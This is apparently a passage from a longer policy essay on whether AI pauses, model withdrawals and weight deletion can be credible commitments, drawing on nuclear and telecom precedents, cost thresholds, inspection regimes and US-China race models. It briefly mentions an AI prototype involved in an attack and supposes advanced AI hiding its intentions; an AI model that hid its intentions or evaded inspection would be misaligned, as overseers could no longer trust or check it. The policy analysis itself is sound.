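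In June, Anthropic (2026) asked for a more regular version of this power, suggesting that an agency might fine developers, bar them from releasing further models until they had fixed a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation and wrote that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". In November he extended the idea to training and to models that a company uses only internally.

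President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. After OpenAI's September pause, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers. That month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI.

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their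 work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to pause or withdraw anything.

### Two orders to remove AI technology

Governments have also ordered the removal of AI systems and chips already in use, for reasons that had little to do with dangerous models.

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the government had a substitute.

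In March a federal judge in California blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon decision that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic and the White House still signed the September accord together. The order is weak evidence that governments will give up dangerous AI, because the dispute was about Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its models.

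China's order, which concerned hardware, fits the decision rule. In November 2025 people familiar with the policy told reporters that Beijing had instructed state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

Beijing told data centres to remove chips because it wanted to depend less on American suppliers, much as Western governments wanted to depend less on Huawei. It did not publish the instruction, and outsiders could not tell how many chips the centres had removed. The instruction was also narrower than a national ban, and in January 2026 the authorities reportedly let some private Chinese companies buy advanced American chips.

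### What happens to a retired model

Companies regularly withdraw AI models for commercial reasons, but they usually stop running a model for customers without deleting its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists.

Storing a withdrawn model costs very little. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. Unlike the idle reactors, the weights do not rust or need a maintenance crew. To bring the model back, the company needs only suitable chips and software that can still run it.

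When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who had grown attached to its manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The first withdrawal was not for safety reasons, but it shows that customers can get a retired model back when the company still has the weights.

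OpenAI has also mothballed a model for security reasons. After the Hugging Face incident, it said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" a research prototype involved in the attack, so that its own researchers could no longer use it. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype. Encrypted weights can't be read without a key, but whoever holds the key can decrypt them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

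Critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Amodei mentions the same accusation in his September essay, along with charges of hype and "doomerism", and replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and profit.

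The company's June proposal contains a better answer, because it would exempt small companies. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override most state laws that are stricter, and wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company mainly seeking protection from regulators would probably want the opposite on both points.

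These replies do less to answer the worry that a coordinated slowdown could protect the companies already in front, even if everyone involved sincerely agreed to it for safety reasons. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also acknowledged that some useful forms are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because such agreements can protect the market leaders.

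Other critics say the companies ask too little of themselves. The Next Web notes that a company proposing an industry-wide pause keeps building until the industry agrees to one. Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposed laws but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for the systems it is racing to build.

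## What the cases imply for AI commitments

The money already invested in AI is one reason to doubt a promise to pause it, but the cases show that this reason is not enough on its own. New York and LILCO gave up Shoreham, a finished reactor that had cost $5.6 billion, probably about as much as a leading AI model costs today.

Under the decision rule, the obstacle to giving up a finished asset is the value it can still produce, not the money already spent on it. The cases are therefore much less useful against a sceptic who concedes the point about sunk costs but argues that AI is too valuable to stop.

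*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In a forum comment, Maas put the full list at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed checking. He thinks people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies get little attention, and because people easily assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

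He may well be right, but his list, like the table of ten cases, omits the technologies that governments considered stopping and then built anyway.

Maas also warned that AI lacked several features that had made restraint easier in the past. Many of the abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn anything, were controlled by a single institution, or were unpopular. Public dislike of AI has become more common since he wrote. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But AI companies can still sell each model while developing the next one, which the designers of nuclear-powered aircraft could not do.

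### Four different promises

"Pausing AI" can mean several things. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop training it, hold back its release, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Other developers would then do the same. The table separates four promises that a company or government might make and gives the nearest case for each.

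| Promise | Nearest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Not to start a training run | The reactor at St. Pantaleon, dropped at the planning stage | The company already owns the data centre and can use it for other work |
| Not to release a finished model | Zwentendorf, Nord Stream 2 | The company can still use the model internally |
| To withdraw a model in use | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Switching off a model is quick, unless its weights are public |
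| To destroy weights or data centres | South Africa's bombs for weights, the Krasnoyarsk radar for data centres | Deleting one copy of the weights leaves any others intact |

A promise not to start a training run should be the easiest to keep, because the company has not yet paid for the run and no customers depend on the result. A promise not to release a finished model is harder to keep and prevents less harm than it seems to. The Zwentendorf nuclear plant produced no electricity while it stood idle, but a company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research from the day training ends.

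Withdrawing a model is physically much easier than removing Huawei's radios. Anthropic suspended two models in the summer of 2026 without having to remove any equipment. Models with published weights are the exception. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer cannot restrict access to such a model afterwards, so they recommend not publishing the weights of frontier models at all.

Few proposals go as far as destroying data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The paper considers scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which is the kind of delay that American officials wanted at Krasnoyarsk.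 The draft treaty would instead keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes it closer to mothballing than to dismantling.

### The decision rule for a finished model

In a hypothetical case, a company has spent $4 billion training a frontier model but has not released it. The model would bring in $14 billion over 18 months before newer models replaced it, and running it would cost $5 billion. Cancelling it would cost $1 billion in broken contracts. Before training, stopping would have been worthwhile if the expected harm exceeded $5 billion (14 − 5 − 4). Now it is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds $10 billion (14 − 5 + 1).

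Delaying a model costs far less than scrapping it. The model would earn $9 billion after running costs, or $0.5 billion a month, so a six-week delay costs about $0.75 billion if newer models still replace it on the original date. The company should accept that delay if six weeks of safety work would prevent more than $0.75 billion of expected harm. The lower cost may explain why the halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks. Those halts are good evidence that developers will delay a model, but much weaker evidence that they will scrap one.

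These figures assume that the company bears all the harm. If it bears only a tenth, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will release the model unless total expected harm exceeds $100 billion. Making the company liable for half would lower that threshold to $20 billion. Liability law can therefore add more credibility to a promise than stronger wording can.

### What a rival's gain does to the threshold

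Austria did not have to worry that another country would gain a lasting advantage over it by running a reactor. An AI company has to consider what its competitors will do. Let G be what the company loses because a rival gains from its absence, and let a be the share of the harm that stopping would actually prevent. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model, much of the harm will happen anyway. With V, C and D as before, stopping pays if

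aH > V − C + D + G.

| Situation | G | a | Stopping pays if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 1 | $10 billion |
| A rival takes lasting advantage | $5 billion | 1 | $15 billion |
| The rival also causes half the harm anyway | $5 billion | 0.5 | $30 billion |
| Both stop under an agreement | 0 | 1 | $10 billion |

In this example, having a rival triples the threshold, and an agreement that both sides keep brings it back down. If the rival is more careless than the company, stopping might prevent no harm, and then no threshold would be high enough.

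*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The more the winner gains over the loser, the worse the catastrophe has to be before pausing is in a state's own interest. When the two states are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other races to overtake it. When the gap is between these extremes, under some conditions both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat.

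Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how the leaders who would make the decision weigh the risk.

A leader can show some restraint even without an agreement, though two estimates suggest that if it stopped alone, its rival would catch up in months rather than years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop. In one solution, the company in front races some distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. How long the rival takes depends on how much it has been copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), the follower is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. Once the leader stops, there is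 less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months instead of six. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

### Deleted weights are cheap to replace

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists three common objections to them: AI is software, it advances much faster, and private companies control it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. The review adds that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it helps to know which policies would fail for AI.

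The software objection matters most for how long a pause would last. In the invented example, a company that keeps the weights can release the model whenever the expected harm falls below $9 billion. If it has deleted every copy, it must spend $4 billion to retrain the model, so it will do that only if the expected harm is below $5 billion. Deletion therefore seems to protect a promise the way dismantling protects a closed reactor.

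But this protection wears off as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If training costs fell at that pace, replacing the $4 billion model would cost about $0.44 billion after two years, and the threshold would be back up to almost $8.6 billion. Reactors and radars did not get nine times cheaper to rebuild in two years. The falling cost is also why the draft treaty would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, deleting a model would mostly delay its replacement.

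A government that keeps the weights can restart later, as it could with a mothballed reactor, so it may be willing to stop sooner when it is unsure of the danger. But other countries then have less reason to believe the stop will last.

### What inspectors could see

Copied weights are of little use without chips, which is the best reply to the worry about copying. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

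Seeing a data centre, however, would not confirm that it had stopped training and now served customers, just as satellites could not confirm Gorbachev's halt in construction at Krasnoyarsk. Inspectors would have to go inside and check what the chips were doing, and the draft treaty would give them continuing physical access at first.

Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No one knows how to find every cluster that small. But methods that work in small experiments often fail at scale, and testing them properly takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to detect.

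Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI systems that review a company's code for forbidden research. Some have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI developers could have inspectors on site too. Checking compliance is also easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. That advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because an AI researcher is far easier to copy and hide than a human.

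Checks do not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other finds out too late. A cheat caught in time is back in the race and gets 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%.

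Inspectors would have less time to catch a secret project the longer a pause lasted. Gan assumes that the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could overtake the frozen leader in 12 months at the start but in 5.74 months two years later. Inspectors would have to look more often to keep the same chance of catching it. In Gan's units, enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. Pausing is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing, so they would stop paying for the inspections after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

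Gan compares this with a plan from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. But Gan seems right that a long pause needs either inspections that get cheaper over time or some limit on the supply of new chips.

### Would a rival accept second place?

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries don't need trust if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two countries could check and the limits of such checks.

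Even with inspections, a pause freezes the gap between leader and follower. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Gan's example assumes that both countries would have an equal share of control after a race, which avoids this problem. If the follower expects a larger share than that from racing, it has less to gain from a pause and will give up less for inspections. The review of nuclear comparisons draws the same lesson from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have locked in an American advantage.

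China might still accept a pause in exchange for something else it wants, as the Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar to get the START treaty. But it is hard to think of anything that would compensate a country for staying behind in a technology it considers decisive.

### Governments that want AI for themselves

A government that wants frontier AI for its own military may be reluctant to stop a company from building it. The Pentagon has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the governments in the cases had less need for what they gave up. New York did not need the Shoreham nuclear plant to defend itself, and South Africa gave up its bombs when it no longer thought it needed them.

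A government that owns an AI system has a selfish reason to stop if the fear is that people will lose control of it, because the government is in danger too. It has no such reason if the fear is that it will use the system against other countries. The Soviet radar posed this second kind of danger, so it took outside pressure to remove it.

### Creating an approval stage

Unlike reactors and pipelines, many AI systems have never needed approval to operate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day government review of frontier models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review was voluntary and the government could not use it to block a launch. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but these focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports,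 according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The difference is getting smaller. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's newer framework as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An unpublished licensing system is a poor basis for a promise, because nobody outside the government can check whether the government has kept its promise.

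Governments can also require a new approval after companies have invested, as the European Union did with Nord Stream 2. Stopping an AI model later would then cost less, because an owner without the approval has a weaker claim to compensation.

The approval stage would need to come early, before anything like Shoreham's low-power tests makes stopping more expensive. A trained model can be stolen or put to work inside the company before anyone applies to release it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive checks. Requiring approval before training would avoid much of this, but regulators would have to judge a model that nobody could yet test.

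### Substitutes for a general-purpose tool

Long Island could get electricity from other plants instead of Shoreham. A frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and does research, so a substitute is harder to name.

This is a serious objection to withdrawing all advanced AI, but a weaker one to pausing the next model. Customers cannot depend on a model they have never used, and they would keep the current one, so ordinary users would not notice a pause in training at first. If a single company withdraws a model, customers can usually switch to a competitor's. A coordinated withdrawal would leave them with only older models, and they would object much more strongly.

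### Promises that have to survive success

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related problem. If the United States seems likely to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, a rival might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use such AI to threaten another country's survival.

The obvious method is for a government to tie its own hands. For example, the president could make the promise in public, and Congress could demand more say over the use of force. In the simplest version of the model, a government that would like to dominate others keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

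They identify two reasons why the penalty for breaking the promise may be too small. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the government makes the promise while other countries can still constrain it, but has to keep that promise after AI has made it far stronger. A scandal or a trade boycott that would worry it today might then hardly matter. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government's aims can change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious when domination is within reach.

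Spending money to show good intentions also works badly here. An aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, so it would spend as much to look peaceful.

Both problems also apply to a promise to pause AI. A developer whose models earn little may promise to stop at a danger threshold, then reach it when the models earn billions, so the penalty has to grow with the business. The European Union's maximum fine for ignoring a request to withdraw a model grows with turnover, since it is 3% for a large company, but it may still be too small. A company that gets 30% of its turnover from a model and expects a single fine may prefer to pay. Intentions can also change when boards replace chief executives or governments lose elections.

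The comparison is imperfect because Patell and Guest consider a state that may already be too powerful for anyone to punish. A company that has promised to pause still depends on courts, customers and electricity suppliers, and a state that has promised to pause does not yet have the AI that would free it from outside pressure. Penalties are therefore more likely to work for a pause than for the promise Patell and Guest consider, provided the penalties apply before the dangerous model exists. This is another reason to attach them to training instead of release.

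Foreclosure would remove the temptation altogether. Patell and Guest consider building AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or that refuses to help its owner dominate others. Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed. Inspectors in South Africa faced the same problem when they tried to rule out undeclared uranium.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas could suit a pause better. A country could keep many of its AI chips on foreign territory and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. For a pause, the trigger could be a forbidden training run. The penalty would then grow with the number of chips, which is roughly what makes cheating worthwhile. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

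### A pause that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett, who has written against a long pause, has the opposite worry, that a pause might be hard to end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through laws with no fixed expiry date. Some moratoriums have been short, such as the one scientists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Others became permanent. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to the 1963 treaty, and Germany's three-month halt to some of its reactors after Fukushima became part of a full nuclear phase-out.

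Barnett expects an AI pause to drift the same way because nobody can prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Waiting could also make restarting more frightening, because chips would pile up during the pause and AI might improve very suddenly when it ended. He thinks a pause lasting decades would eventually require worldwide surveillance, because training keeps getting cheaper, and would deprive people of the wealth and medical advances that AI could bring.

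The Zwentendorf and Barnwell cases support his view up to a point, since neither plant opened even when the politics became more favourable. But both plants were decaying during the debate, whereas stored model weights don't decay. A company that has kept its chips and staff could resume training within days, as OpenAI did in October, so a long AI pause would have to rest on law and politics alone. Taiwan's case suggests that even a popular ban can lose support once the substitutes start to fail.

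Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might last for decades. They would lift it after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that worked, among other conditions. They concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more dangerously. The conditions for lifting the treaty are sensible, but vague enough that a cautious government could always find one that had not been met.

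An expiry date would reduce this risk, because governments would have to agree again to keep the pause going. It would also weaken the pause, because any country that wanted to resume could refuse to renew it, and companies would stockpile chips before the date. With no expiry date, a single country that wanted to keep the pause could block the others from ending it legally, and they might then leave it altogether. The choice depends on whether restarting too early would be worse than restarting too late, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about that too.
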